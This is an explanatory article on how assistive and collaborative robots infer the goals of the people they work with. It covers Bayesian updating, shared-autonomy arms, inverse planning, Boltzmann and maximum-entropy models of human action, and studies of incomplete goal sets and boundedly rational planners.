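# How robots infer the goals and intentions of the people they work with

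## What a robot needs to work out about its human partner

Goal inference in robotics means using a person's movements and commands to estimate what they are trying to do, early enough for a robot to help. It matters wherever people and machines share a task and the person does not specify every step, as with assistive arms, factory workbenches, robots that pass objects to people, and automated cars.

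The main difficulty is that a robot may have to start helping before its partner has shown what they want. Suppose a woman with limited use of her arms is using a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two mugs, tea and coffee, that stand a hand's width apart. For much of the reach, the paths to the two mugs are nearly the same. The arm could finish the movement more steadily than she can, but if it waits until her choice is clear, she does all the work, and if it guesses wrong, she has to steer against it. The problem is much the same if she reaches with her own hand and a robot beside her has to turn the mug's handle towards her.

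Her *goal* is the outcome she is trying to reach in this task, which is to have the tea mug in the gripper. Her *intention* is that goal plus the next steps she plans to take towards it, such as approaching from the left to catch the handle. Two people can have the same goal but different intentions. Her *internal state* is anything about her that affects what she does but that no sensor can measure directly, including her goal, her fatigue and how closely she is watching the gripper.

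The robot's *goal set* is the list of goals it treats as possible, here the two mugs. Its *belief* is the probability it currently gives to each goal. Its *human model* is an assumption about how likely she is to make each movement, given a goal and a situation. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, stress that the goal set has to contain the true goal, because the robot considers only the goals in that set. If she reaches for the sugar bowl behind the tea mug, a robot with only the two mugs in its goal set will give the tea mug a steadily higher probability.

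### Bayes' rule with two mugs

The robot can revise its belief with Bayes' rule each time she moves. It multiplies the old probability of each goal by the probability that a person with that goal would have done what she just did, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For a goal *g*, an action *a* and a situation *s*:

$$b_{\text{new}}(g) \propto P(a \mid s, g)\; b_{\text{old}}(g)$$

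Suppose the robot starts with even odds and, according to its human model, people veer left on 60% of their pushes when they want the tea and on 20% when they want the coffee. She veers left. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching rate gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the tea and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the coffee. Dividing each by their total, 0.40, gives 75% for the tea and 25% for the coffee. A second push to the left raises the probability of tea to 90%.

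Apart from her pushes, the designer chose every number in that calculation. If she drinks coffee four mornings in five and the robot starts from those odds, the same first push raises the probability of tea to only 43%. The human model matters at least as much as the starting odds. Suppose a tremor makes her veer left 45% of the time when she wants tea and 35% of the time when she wants coffee. Starting from even odds, a robot whose model includes these rates would be about 62% sure she wants tea after two pushes to the left. A robot that still assumes 60% and 20% would be 90% sure, even though its arithmetic is correct.

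Designers commonly calculate such percentages using Boltzmann rationality, a formula in which an action's probability falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the best action. They can also estimate the percentages from recordings of people.

### Sensing, inferring, acting and watching

The human partner keeps moving while the robot calculates, so a single update to the robot's belief about her is not much use. The robot senses what she does, updates its belief, acts on it, and then senses her response, which it uses for the next update.

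With a joystick-driven arm, the response is easy to see because the user's hand is on the stick. In this arrangement, called *shared autonomy*, her input and the robot's own decisions jointly move one machine. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies almost the same scene, with a tissue and a cup close together. The arm blends the user's command with its own, and gives its own more weight as it becomes more confident about her goal and the gripper nears the object. If she lets go of the stick, the arm takes over completely. Letting go therefore works as consent, and pushing the other way works as a correction. But to choose sensibly between them, she has to know which object the arm has settled on, and the shortest path to the tissue may look just like a path to the cup. So when the arm is heading for the tissue, it favours movements that are much more typical of someone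 reaching for the tissue than of someone reaching for the cup.

At a shared workbench, the person's goal keeps changing because each finished step leads to another. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025) built a robot for an assembly task in which the person lines up pairs of parts and the robot pushes them together. The robot tracks which pair comes next, and whether the person is working alone or wants to guide the arm by hand after something has gone wrong. If it reaches out to offer guidance and finds it has misread the person, it goes back to working by itself. Between observations, the robot assumes a fixed probability that the person has kept the same goal and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other goals. With two mugs to choose from and a 90% chance that the person keeps the same goal,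 a 90% belief that they want the mug of tea would fall to 82% before the next observation. This makes the robot slower to become certain but quicker to notice when the person changes their mind.

In a handover, the question is whether the person is taking the object now. *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* (2026) says the robot has to establish that the person has made contact, is pulling in the intended direction and is actively taking the object. A soft, yielding arm makes this harder because its own movement can look like the start of a release. The robot in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026) makes small movements and measures the resulting force. It should let go only once the person's grasp is firm, and not when a hand merely brushes the object.

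A car approaching a pedestrian at the kerb has no such contact to rely on and less time to decide. It can sense where the person is standing, how fast they are walking and perhaps where they are looking. From that it has to judge whether they mean to cross. It then slows down or carries on, and sees whether they step out. Meanwhile the pedestrian is guessing what the car will do, so each one's behaviour depends on what the other seems about to do. A wrong guess is also more dangerous here than with the mugs, where it would waste a few seconds and perhaps spill some tea.

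Most robots draw conclusions about their partner only after the person has acted, which is why *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes the usual methods as passive. The handover robot that nudges the object to feel the person's response is an exception.

### Goals, collaborative features and motion

Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, sort the research by what the robot is trying to find out. Some researchers infer goals and intentions, ranging from a team's overall strategy to the spot where a hand will end up. Others infer "collaborative features", such as the person's fatigue, capability or trust in the robot. Still others predict how the hand or the whole body will move next, often without representing a goal.

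At the table, the robot has to work out which mug she wants, how tired she is, and where the gripper or her hand will be in half a second. The answers affect one another. A sloppy push from a tired person is weaker evidence about the mug than the same push from a rested person, so the robot's estimate of her fatigue should change its human model. Hoffman and colleagues call the boundary between goals and motion blurry. They describe one system that infers the goal and feeds it to a neural network that generates the movement, and another that classifies the type of movement and uses that to infer the goal.

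How much a robot needs to infer depends on its job. A robot that only has to stay out of its partner's way can manage by predicting how her hand will move. In their review, which excludes automated driving, Hoffman and colleagues find that robots that move among pedestrians rarely infer high-level intent, and that most predict motion from moment to moment. A robot arm that is supposed to fetch the mug has to infer her goal.

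### From plan recognition to anticipation

*Team Plan Recognition*, a review, traces the problem of inferring people's goals to psychologists and AI researchers who wanted to test theories of how observers understand other people's actions, and cites a 1978 paper by Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson. Kautz (1991) described plan recognition as the inverse of plan synthesis, since it works from actions to a goal rather than from a goal to actions. The early applications were in story understanding, conversation and computer interfaces.

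Much of this work, including *Generalized Plan Recognition* (Kautz and Allen, 1986), used logic to check whether the observed actions were necessary or sufficient for a given goal. This is little help with the mugs, since a push forward is compatible with both goals. Later versions used probabilities and could rank the possible goals, but someone had to supply the probability of each action under each goal or estimate it from a large set of recordings.

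Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, calculated the probability of each goal an agent might have from the way it moved. Their method, *inverse planning*, assumes that the agent plans its route roughly rationally, works out how likely each move would be under each goal, and applies Bayes' rule. They compared the results with the judgments of 16 people who watched dots move through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When a dot went around the wall even though the gap offered a shorter way to goal B, both the people and the model rated goal B less likely. A version of the model that allowed the dot to change its goal correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, against 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal.

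However, a crude rule based only on the dot's last move reached 0.96, and a few trials accounted for most of the difference. The experiment also measured what observers expect of a moving dot, so it is evidence that people read one another as roughly rational. It did not test whether a tired woman with a joystick behaves that way, though robot builders have used the same kind of model for her.

In *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, Hoffman and Breazeal (2007) simulated a cart factory where a person brought parts to a workbench and a robot fetched the tools. The robot assumed only that the person would be roughly consistent, not that they would act rationally. It counted which tool had been needed after each state of the workbench, turned the counts into probabilities, and used them to compare the expected time of fetching a tool early with that of waiting.

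With a simulated partner who always brought the same part next, waiting was the robot's best choice for the first four rounds, and fetching the welder was best from the fifth. When the partner brought that part only 70% of the time, waiting remained best for 12 rounds. In another situation, swapping the rivet gun for a wrench in advance was never the best choice in 31 rounds, however regular the partner was, because a mistake would have wasted too much time. So the robot could be nearly certain of the next step and still do better by not acting on that prediction. With real participants, the anticipating robot improved the best building times but did not improve the average by a statistically significant amount.

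### Why people are hard to infer

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, call intent inference more mature than the related problems of inferring what a person believes and what people and robots both know. It is still hard, and Hoffman and colleagues say this is because people are complex, they adapt, and there is no settled definition of intention.

Robot builders have mostly dealt with the complexity by simplifying the problem. In 2023 Hoffman and colleagues found that inference often worked only in narrow domains, such as picking one of a few possible goals, and that predictions generally covered a short period. Models in which people maximise a reward leave out habit and impulse, such as when someone reaches for coffee because they do so every morning. These models also tend to use a single standard of rational behaviour, although what counts as a sensible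 movement varies with the person and the circumstances.

The system that Fu and colleagues tested in 2026 relaxes some of these assumptions. It uses a large language model to propose goals from a description of the scene, and revises the list as the task goes on. But it still judges each goal by how well the user's joystick input matches the movement the robot would make for that goal, which works to the extent that the user steers the way the robot would.

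Adaptation makes prediction harder because the robot's help changes the behaviour it is trying to predict. Hoffman and Breazeal saw this in the cart factory, where participants who noticed the robot changing its behaviour tried new building orders to work out what it was doing, which slowed the learning. At the table, if the arm drifts towards the coffee, the person may push left much harder than she would have done alone, or she may settle for the coffee.

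Hoffman and colleagues found that the word "intention" is used for strategies, choices of object, preferences and even future trajectories. Huang and colleagues define it as the person's desired goal, without including the next steps. The belief-desire-intention models of the 1990s were more ambitious, allowing for false beliefs and for conditional plans, such as drinking tea unless it has gone cold. Most current systems simply select an intention from a list.

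The looseness also makes progress hard to measure. Researchers can check a motion forecast against where the hand went, but they have no comparable way to check an inferred intention, so they usually judge by whether the task succeeded. By that measure, a robot arm that wrongly inferred that its partner wanted the coffee, but moved too weakly to stop her reaching the tea, would count as having understood her.

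## Deciding which goals to consider and which signals to use

The designer must first decide what kind of goal to put in the robot's goal set. This choice determines how much the robot can help and how many possibilities it has to weigh.

| Kind of goal | At the table with the two mugs | What it lets the robot do | Size of the goal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The tea mug | Finish the reach | One entry per object in view |
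| Task step | Put the tea mug in the sink | Carry on after the grasp | Objects multiplied by what she could do with each |
| Strategy | Clear the table before making breakfast | Choose its own share of the work | As many as the designer can write down, each with many orders of steps |
| Continuous preference | How much she minds a spill compared with a slow pour | Adjust how it moves | Infinite |

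Once the gripper has closed on an object, a list of objects no longer helps identify the goal. Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *I See What You Want* that when someone picks up an apple, it could be going on a plate, into a basket or to another person. A robot taking over at that point needs to know which.

Longer tasks bring longer lists of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which an observer guesses what word someone is spelling with lettered blocks. Nine to eleven blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words. For exact inference, a program has to work out how a person would move the blocks to spell each word, so the amount of computation rises in proportion to the number of words.

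### When the true goal is missing

A short list of goals takes less computation, but Bayes' rule does not reveal when the list is too short. Suppose the person wants the sugar bowl, which is not on the list, and makes a push that is unlikely for either mug, with a probability under the human model of 6% if she wants tea and 2% if she wants coffee. Starting from even odds, the robot multiplies each probability by 0.5 to get 0.03 and 0.01, then rescales these to 75% and 25%. A second such push raises tea to 90%. The robot reached the same beliefs earlier from pushes ten times as likely (60% and 20%), because rescaling keeps only the ratio. The small total before rescaling, 0.04 instead of 0.40, is the only sign that neither goal fits, and the basic method discards it.

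Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, tested what an incomplete list does to users. Their system, VOSA, builds its goal set from a camera on the robot's wrist. An off-the-shelf detector counts the objects, a clustering program divides the camera's depth points into that many groups, and the centre of each group becomes a candidate goal. VOSA then scores each candidate *g*:

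$$c(g) = 0.3\,(u_h \cdot u_g) + 0.7\,e^{-d(g)}$$

The first term measures how closely the joystick command $u_h$ matches the direction to the candidate, $u_g$. The second rises as the distance $d(g)$ shrinks. The robot helps the person reach the candidate with the highest score, and its share of control grows with that score, up to 80%.

Eighteen people from a university campus each did three tasks with the joystick alone, with VOSA and with a baseline that used the same formula but got the object positions in advance. They did not know which system they were using.

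In the first task, the baseline was an oracle because its list was complete. VOSA's completion time was within 10.5% of the oracle's, a difference of about 8 seconds, and shorter than with the joystick alone. Joystick input with VOSA was within 16.3% of the oracle's, which the researchers call weak support for their claim that VOSA takes no more effort.

In the second task, the target stood behind and between two other objects. The baseline's list of possible goals included only those two, so it kept pulling towards them. VOSA and the joystick without assistance were both faster than the baseline and took less effort. One participant said of the baseline, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!", and nobody preferred it. The scores in this formula do not have to add up to one, so the baseline could in principle have given both objects low scores. Its scores stayed high because they depend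 mostly on distance, and the target was close to both objects. The researchers designed this task to make the baseline fail, so it shows how the failure happens but not how often it would happen in a kitchen.

In the third task, a person kept adding and moving bottles, so the baseline's list went out of date. VOSA needed 1.7% less time and 7.7% less input than the baseline, but neither difference was statistically significant. Without a list, the baseline would amount to plain joystick control, which was slower than VOSA in the first and third tasks. The researchers did give VOSA some help by telling it where objects could be put down.

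### Proposing goals on the spot

VOSA treats every visible object as a candidate and does not consider what people usually do with it. *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) narrows the list with a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text. If a user steers a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot, the pot is the more likely goal even if the jar is nearer the laptop. One model proposes sensible pairs of skill and object, such as "pour into the pot", and a second chooses among them using recent images of the robot's movement. The system runs the second model several times and offers help only if enough of the answers agree.

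In one study, 13 able-bodied participants completed 88.9% of tasks with Casper and 76.4% without assistance. With two older methods, which judged the target by the gripper's distance and its recent movement, they completed only 40.3% and 45.0%, so help based on poor guesses was worse than no help. Relying on common sense can also make the robot misjudge unusual goals, though the study did not measure this. Someone who really does want the pasta next to the laptop will have to correct the robot.

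A robot still needs to check plausible proposals against what the person does. In the block game, seeing "i" placed on "nk" may bring "pink" to mind. If the player then puts "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes a poor explanation, because someone spelling it would not cover the letter they need next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a program that proposes words from common letter sequences and uses inverse planning to discard those that would make the player's moves irrational. It was about as accurate as checking every word, used a fraction of the computation, and matched the guesses of 100 human observers more closely.

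*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to cooking with a robot. Its system, BALI, starts from a loose request such as "I want something sweet and healthy". A language model suggests dishes that fit the request and the person's actions so far, and revises the list after each action. BALI then plans a few steps ahead and looks for an action that would suit the likely dishes.

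The researchers ran 967 simulated sessions in which the robot did not have the list of 30 recipes. Without asking any questions, BALI caused 4.9 unnecessary steps per session. GOOD, the method described in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), which infers goals from conversation alone, caused 13.4. BALI named the right dish 57.5% of the time and GOOD 56.7%, so BALI's advantage probably came mostly from choosing actions useful for several dishes. When BALI used a larger language model and could ask questions, about two per session, it named the right dish 78.9% of the time and caused 3.1 unnecessary steps.

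A correct list of recipes still worked better. BALI wasted 1.9 steps without asking questions when it was given the 30 recipes, and 0.12 steps when it was also given many ways of making each one. The simulated cooks also never made mistakes, and the researchers ran only three trials with real people. In those trials, the robot took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step.

Jia and colleagues trained a vision-language model on 5,500 robot recordings to describe in free text what the operator is doing and why, instead of choosing from a list of goals. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, its descriptions of the purpose scored 0.82 on average, against 0.56 for the best model without this training. When neither the action nor the purpose had appeared in training, the model scored 0.72. It makes a prediction in under a second, but the prediction is a sentence rather than a set of probabilities,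 and the system has no calibrated measure of confidence. The operator therefore has to approve each prediction before the robot takes over.

### What the person could have done

A robot with a complete goal set can still draw the wrong conclusion if it is mistaken about the person's options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she has not noticed the cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

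Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether she likes flashy packets or wants value for money. If it thinks she saw both packets, it might expect a 90% chance of her picking the flashy one if she likes flashy packets and a 10% chance if she wants value, so seeing her buy it makes the robot 90% sure that she likes flashy packets. But if she saw only the flashy packet, she would have bought it either way, and the odds should stay even.

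The same thing can happen with a joystick. In the VOSA study, the joystick moved the arm either horizontally or vertically, depending on the mode. A robot that assumed diagonal movement was possible could take a purely sideways push as evidence that the person didn't want a mug that was to the side and lower down.

Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of getting a person's options wrong in simulated grids, where a person demonstrates a route and the robot infers how much they mind crossing lava and taking a long trip. The loss was how much less reward the robot earned than it would have if it had known the person's real options. When the robot assumed the person had extra options, including one better than any they really had, as in the supermarket example, the average loss was 0.23. When it also overlooked some of the person's real options, the average loss was 2.06, though a few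 extreme cases drove that average and the median was zero. In the worst cases, the person picked the best of several bad routes, but it was the worst route the robot had considered, so the robot concluded that they liked lava. The researchers suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. However, they drew most of the option sets at random, so the figures are weak evidence of how often robots would misread real people.

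### Joystick, pushes, speech and gaze

Joystick input takes no extra effort from the user, who is already steering, but the first few pushes usually fit several goals. In tests of Casper, accuracy improved as the recorded movement got longer, up to about 100 time steps, and then levelled off.

A push on the arm is quicker. *TATIC* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2026) interprets pushes lasting between 0.53 and 1.98 seconds. The system estimates the force of a push from the torque in the robot's joints, then classifies the push as an instruction to guide the arm along a different path, keep further away, slow down, stop, or switch to another target. Its average F1 score, which combines missed detections and false ones, was 0.904 out of 1. It did best on "switch" (0.951) and worst on "guide" (0.862), which it often confused with "keep further away" because people express both by pushing sideways. When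 the researchers rearranged the workspace, the average fell only to 0.871, while that of a version that described pushes in fixed room coordinates fell to 0.614.

However, the system needed to know where the two targets were to tell which one a "switch" push meant. Using only the force of the push and the arm's speed, it scored 0.52, about the same as guessing. With information about the workspace and how well the push lined up with each target, it scored 0.89. The system also relies on five meanings fixed in advance and does not adapt to individual users.

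People can use speech to name a goal that isn't on the robot's list, but they often leave out details. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* gives the example of "I want oatmeal for breakfast", which leaves open whether to use milk or water and which toppings to prepare. If the robot asks about each detail, the person has to do the work of specifying them all. Speech is also impractical on a noisy building site, and Belsare and colleagues note that many disabled users cannot rely on it. Some systems combine speech with other signals. In a test of *Assistron* (2026), users steered with a joystick for 41.7% of the time and spoke for 14.8%, while the robot worked alone for the rest.

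Gaze can reveal what a person is reaching for before the hand arrives, but people also look at things they do not want. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) distinguishes between reading a person's natural eye movements and having them look at an object deliberately to select it. Deliberate selection is less ambiguous but takes some effort. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) reports a virtual-reality study of a lunar robot arm. Operators finished sooner and reported a lower workload when they looked at a target and then confirmed it than when they used a joystick, but the joystick was better for placing objects precisely.

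### Starting odds and changes of mind

Once the designer has chosen the goals and signals, the robot needs starting odds for each goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* assumes that all goals are equally likely at first. Equal odds can still favor one object, depending on how the designer divides up the list. If the goals are "drink the tea", "wash the tea mug" and "drink the coffee", equal odds imply a two-thirds chance that the person will reach for the tea mug, before she has moved. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead based their starting odds on how common each word is in English.

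Many systems also assume that the goal never changes, which makes them slow to respond when it does. With the 60% and 20% rates for tea and coffee, six pushes to the left raise the robot's estimate for tea to 99.9%. If she then decides on coffee, she has to push in other directions ten times before the robot rates coffee as more likely. The workbench robot guards against this problem by allowing for a change of goal. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks* (2022) calls the problem premature convergence.

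In cooking, a robot also has to work out which of the person's earlier actions still matter, since chopped vegetables are as useful for a stew as for a salad. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that tracks several subsets of the person's past actions and infers a change of goal when none of them fits any known recipe. It then looks for a new recipe that accounts for the latest action and as many of the earlier, more general ones as possible. In simulations of all 870 possible switches between 30 recipes, it recognised the new goal sooner than a method that updated its belief from the latest action alone. In a single demonstration with one of the researchers, it detected a switch from a smoothie to a parfait when the yogurt went into a glass instead of the blender.

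The method depends on a complete list of recipes. If the person had been making something not on the list, their actions would also have stopped fitting any known recipe, and the robot would have concluded that they had changed their mind.

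## Computing a belief about goals from observed actions

Bayes' rule requires the probability of each push under each goal, and the mug example has so far used assumed figures, such as 60% and 20%. Inverse planning derives these probabilities from the effort each movement would take the person.

The designer first scores every action against each goal, usually by the time or effort it takes. In work by Liu and colleagues, a robot arm exaggerates its movements to show which object it is heading for. They reward an action for progress towards the goal and subtract a penalty for effort on the joystick.

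The robot then computes the cost-to-go, $V_g(s)$, which is the lowest total cost at which the person can reach goal *g* from situation *s*. In a small world with discrete moves, a route-finding method such as A* search can do this, as in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023). $Q_g(s,a)$ is the cost of action *a* plus the cost-to-go from the situation it leads to. The difference, $Q_g(s,a) - V_g(s)$, is the action's extra cost, which is zero for the best action.

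Boltzmann rationality turns extra costs into probabilities:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,[Q_g(s,a) - V_g(s)]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta\,[Q_g(s,a') - V_g(s)]}}$$

Finally, the robot applies Bayes' rule as before, multiplying in the probability of each action it has seen.

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks better actions. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of the best action approaches one. The value of β depends on the units of cost. A designer who switches from seconds to tenths of a second multiplies every cost by ten and has to divide β by ten to keep the same predictions, so a β of 10 in one system and 1 in another does not show which system's users are more rational.

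### Three pushes towards the tea

Suppose the tea is on the left, the coffee is on the right, and β is 1.

| Push | Extra cost if she wants tea | Probability | Extra cost if she wants coffee | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 66.5% | 2 | 9.0% |
| Straight | 1 | 24.5% | 1 | 24.5% |
| Right | 2 | 9.0% | 0 | 66.5% |

If the odds start even, one push to the left makes tea $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as coffee, which is an 88% belief in tea. A second push raises the odds to $e^4$, about 55 to 1 (98.2%), and a third raises them to $e^6$, about 403 to 1 (99.8%). A straight push would not change the odds, because it is equally wasteful for both mugs, and a push to the right would cancel one to the left.

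The odds depend only on the extra costs here because both columns contain the same three numbers, so the sums in the formula cancel. Often the sums differ, and then they affect the odds too. For example, if going straight were as good as going right for reaching the coffee, a left push would have a probability of only 6.3% under that goal, and the first push would give odds of 10.5 to 1.

### Why the rule is exponential

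Many other curves also fall as cost rises. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) bases its model of behaviour on the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose a designer has recorded people reaching for the tea and knows only that their pushes had an average extra cost of 0.42. The percentages in the table fit that average, but so would 79% left, 21% right and no straight pushes. A designer who knows only the average has no reason to think that nobody pushes straight.

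The principle is to choose, from all the distributions that fit, the one with the highest entropy, which means the most spread out. Maximising entropy while holding the average cost fixed gives

$$\ln p(a) = -\beta\, c(a) + \text{constant}$$

where $c(a)$ is the extra cost of action *a*. This is the Boltzmann rule, and β is whatever number makes the average come out right. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second justification. If an adversary could choose the true behaviour from everything consistent with the data, this distribution would keep the expected log loss as low as possible. Log loss is a penalty that grows as a forecast gives less probability to what then happens, and it would be infinite for a robot that had ruled out straight pushes and then saw one.

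Both arguments concern what an observer should assume when it knows little, and they do not show that people choose this way. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list other justifications, including an axiom from psychology under which adding an option leaves the relative odds of the existing ones unchanged. This can mislead a robot. If the joystick had two nearly identical left positions, the model would count them separately and raise the chance of a left push from 67% to 80%, although nothing about the person had changed. Their main objection to the model is that people depart from the best action in systematic ways, which random noise does not capture.

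### Soft value iteration

In the mug example, the robot judges each of the person's pushes as if she would act perfectly afterwards. But she may make mistakes later too, so Ziebart and colleagues apply the exponential to whole sequences of actions. The probability of a sequence is proportional to $e^{-\text{total cost}}$, with β absorbed into the units of cost. To compute that probability, the robot must divide this exponential by its sum over every possible sequence. With three possible pushes at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion sequences.

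*Soft value iteration* finds the same sum by working backwards from the last step. When each action has a predictable result *s′*, the equations are:

$$\tilde Q_t(s,a) = C_g(s,a) + \tilde V_{t+1}(s')$$

$$\tilde V_t(s) = -\ln \sum_a e^{-\tilde Q_t(s,a)}$$

The probability of an action is then $e^{\tilde V_t(s) - \tilde Q_t(s,a)}$. With 1,000 positions, this takes about 60,000 small calculations for each goal.

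Ordinary value iteration would use the lowest $\tilde Q$ in the second equation. The soft version also includes the alternatives, which lower the result. If two routes each have a $\tilde Q$ of 5, the ordinary minimum is 5 and the soft minimum is 4.3, so the model predicts that people will favour positions that leave them several good ways to finish.

The original method needs a correction when actions have uncertain results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that the method rewards randomness in the world as well as in the person's choices, which biases the model towards unpredictable places. Ziebart's later version uses *causal entropy*, in which each choice depends only on what has happened so far. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies that version to very large populations of interacting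 agents.

### Updating 50 times a second

A robot arm moves continuously rather than between 1,000 fixed positions, and the joystick's pushes are continuous too. Describing where a gripper is and which way it points takes six numbers, and allowing 50 values for each would give nearly 16 billion combinations.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses an approximation that Dragan and Srinivasa published in 2013. The approximation considers only paths near the best one and treats the cost of straying from that path as bowl-shaped. If the bowl's curvature is the same everywhere, the robot can replace the soft values with ordinary minimum costs. The probability of a push then becomes $e^{V-Q}$, so it again depends only on the push's extra cost. However, the robot no longer accounts for a second good route,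 which probably matters most when there is an obstacle to steer around.

They also chose a cost simple enough to solve with a formula. For a gripper at distance *d* from its target, each time step costs

$$C = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } d > \delta \\ \alpha d/\delta & \text{if } d \le \delta \end{cases}$$

If the gripper moves at a steady speed, the cost-to-go rises in proportion to its distance from the goal when it is far away, and with the square of that distance when it is close. The robot needs only a little arithmetic for each goal, and can update its belief and act on it 50 times a second. The researchers wrote this cost by hand after noticing that users move quickly at first and slow down to line up the gripper. The cost does not account for obstacles, and they call it a baseline.

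A mug can also be grasped in several ways. Javdani and colleagues compute a cost-to-go for each grasp, then combine these values by taking a soft minimum to infer the goal and an ordinary minimum to choose how to help. Their illustration shows 16 grasps for a ball.

### Counting the robot's own movement as evidence

A simpler method is to ignore the individual pushes and compare where the gripper started with where it is now. This works if the person did all the steering. In shared autonomy the arm did some of it, and Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) warned in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* that the method then creates positive feedback. The robot moves towards the goal it has rated as likely, counts that movement as evidence for the goal, and helps more confidently.

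Suppose she pushes left once, which raises the probability of tea to 88%, and then lets go of the stick to think. The arm keeps moving left for two more steps. A robot that infers her goal from the arm's position counts three moves to the left and raises the probability to 99.8%. If she wanted the coffee, she would have to push right three times just to get back to even odds.

The remedy is to multiply only the probabilities of her own inputs $u_t$, each judged from the position $x_t$ where she made it:

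$$P(\text{inputs} \mid g) = \prod_t P(u_t \mid x_t, g)$$

The robot still uses where the gripper is, but not the path the gripper took to get there. While she does nothing and the gripper is far from both mugs, the belief stays at 88%.

The remedy fails close to the mugs. The cost function above assigns a lower value to waiting within distance δ of a mug than to waiting elsewhere, so waiting there counts as evidence for that mug even if the arm brought the gripper there. The method also assumes that she steers as she would without help.

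Not all later systems have adopted the remedy. VOSA, the camera-based system from 2025, scores each candidate mostly by how close the gripper is to it, so a candidate's score rises as the arm moves towards it, whoever caused the movement.

### People who plan only a few steps ahead

A Boltzmann model treats a person as if she had worked out every route to her goal and made mistakes only in carrying out the plan. But people often start a task before they have thought it through. Someone who loads a tray and then finds it will not fit past the coffee machine, for example, has failed to plan far enough ahead.

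Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model mistakes as errors in planning. Their simulated person does a limited amount of searching for a route, follows the partial plan, and then plans again. The limit varies at random. The search usually explores the most promising position next, judged by the distance covered so far plus a rough estimate of the distance left, but it sometimes picks a worse one.

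The program Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) keeps a collection of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. As the person moves, it extends only the plans that have run out, so it never has to solve the whole task in advance for every goal. It then gives more weight to guesses that match what happened and drops poor ones.

One test used a maze game in which a player collects one of three gems, some behind locked doors, and each key works only once. Eight people watched ten routes, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure, and judged which gem the player wanted. Their judgments correlated at 0.89 with the beliefs SIPS computed, and at 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann model. On one route the player turned back to fetch a second key, and the Boltzmann model kept favouring the wrong gem because it treats undoing earlier moves as a fairly likely random slip.

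In a separate test of accuracy on computer-generated routes, SIPS ranked the right gem first 74% of the time after only a quarter of the route. A Boltzmann model that had to compute its own solution to the maze never beat chance, because its calculation did not converge. It also took an average of 154 seconds per step, compared with 0.86 for SIPS. The researchers gave another Boltzmann model the observed routes in advance. Its accuracy was 44% after a quarter of the route and 80% after three-quarters, when SIPS was still at 74%. SIPS was better early on, when help is most useful, but it had an advantage because many of the routes came from the planning model it assumes.

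The researchers also tried SIPS on the moves of five real players. Three-quarters of the way through, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a version of the block-word game. These results are encouraging, but five players is a very small sample. The 2020 program needed 28 seconds per step in the largest test, which would have been too slow for steering a robot arm, though a delay of a second or so might be acceptable between the steps of an assembly job.

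Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, added slips of action and temporary confusion about the goal, such as spelling "paer" for "pear". In the maze, their full model correlated at 0.87 with the judgments of 18 people. On one route, the player wasted a key and could no longer reach the red gem. The observers recognised that the player wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, but the Boltzmann model shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key. A robot using that model would misread people just when they had blocked their own way and could use help. When the only mistakes were a few false steps, though, the Boltzmann model matched people's judgments slightly better than the full model did.

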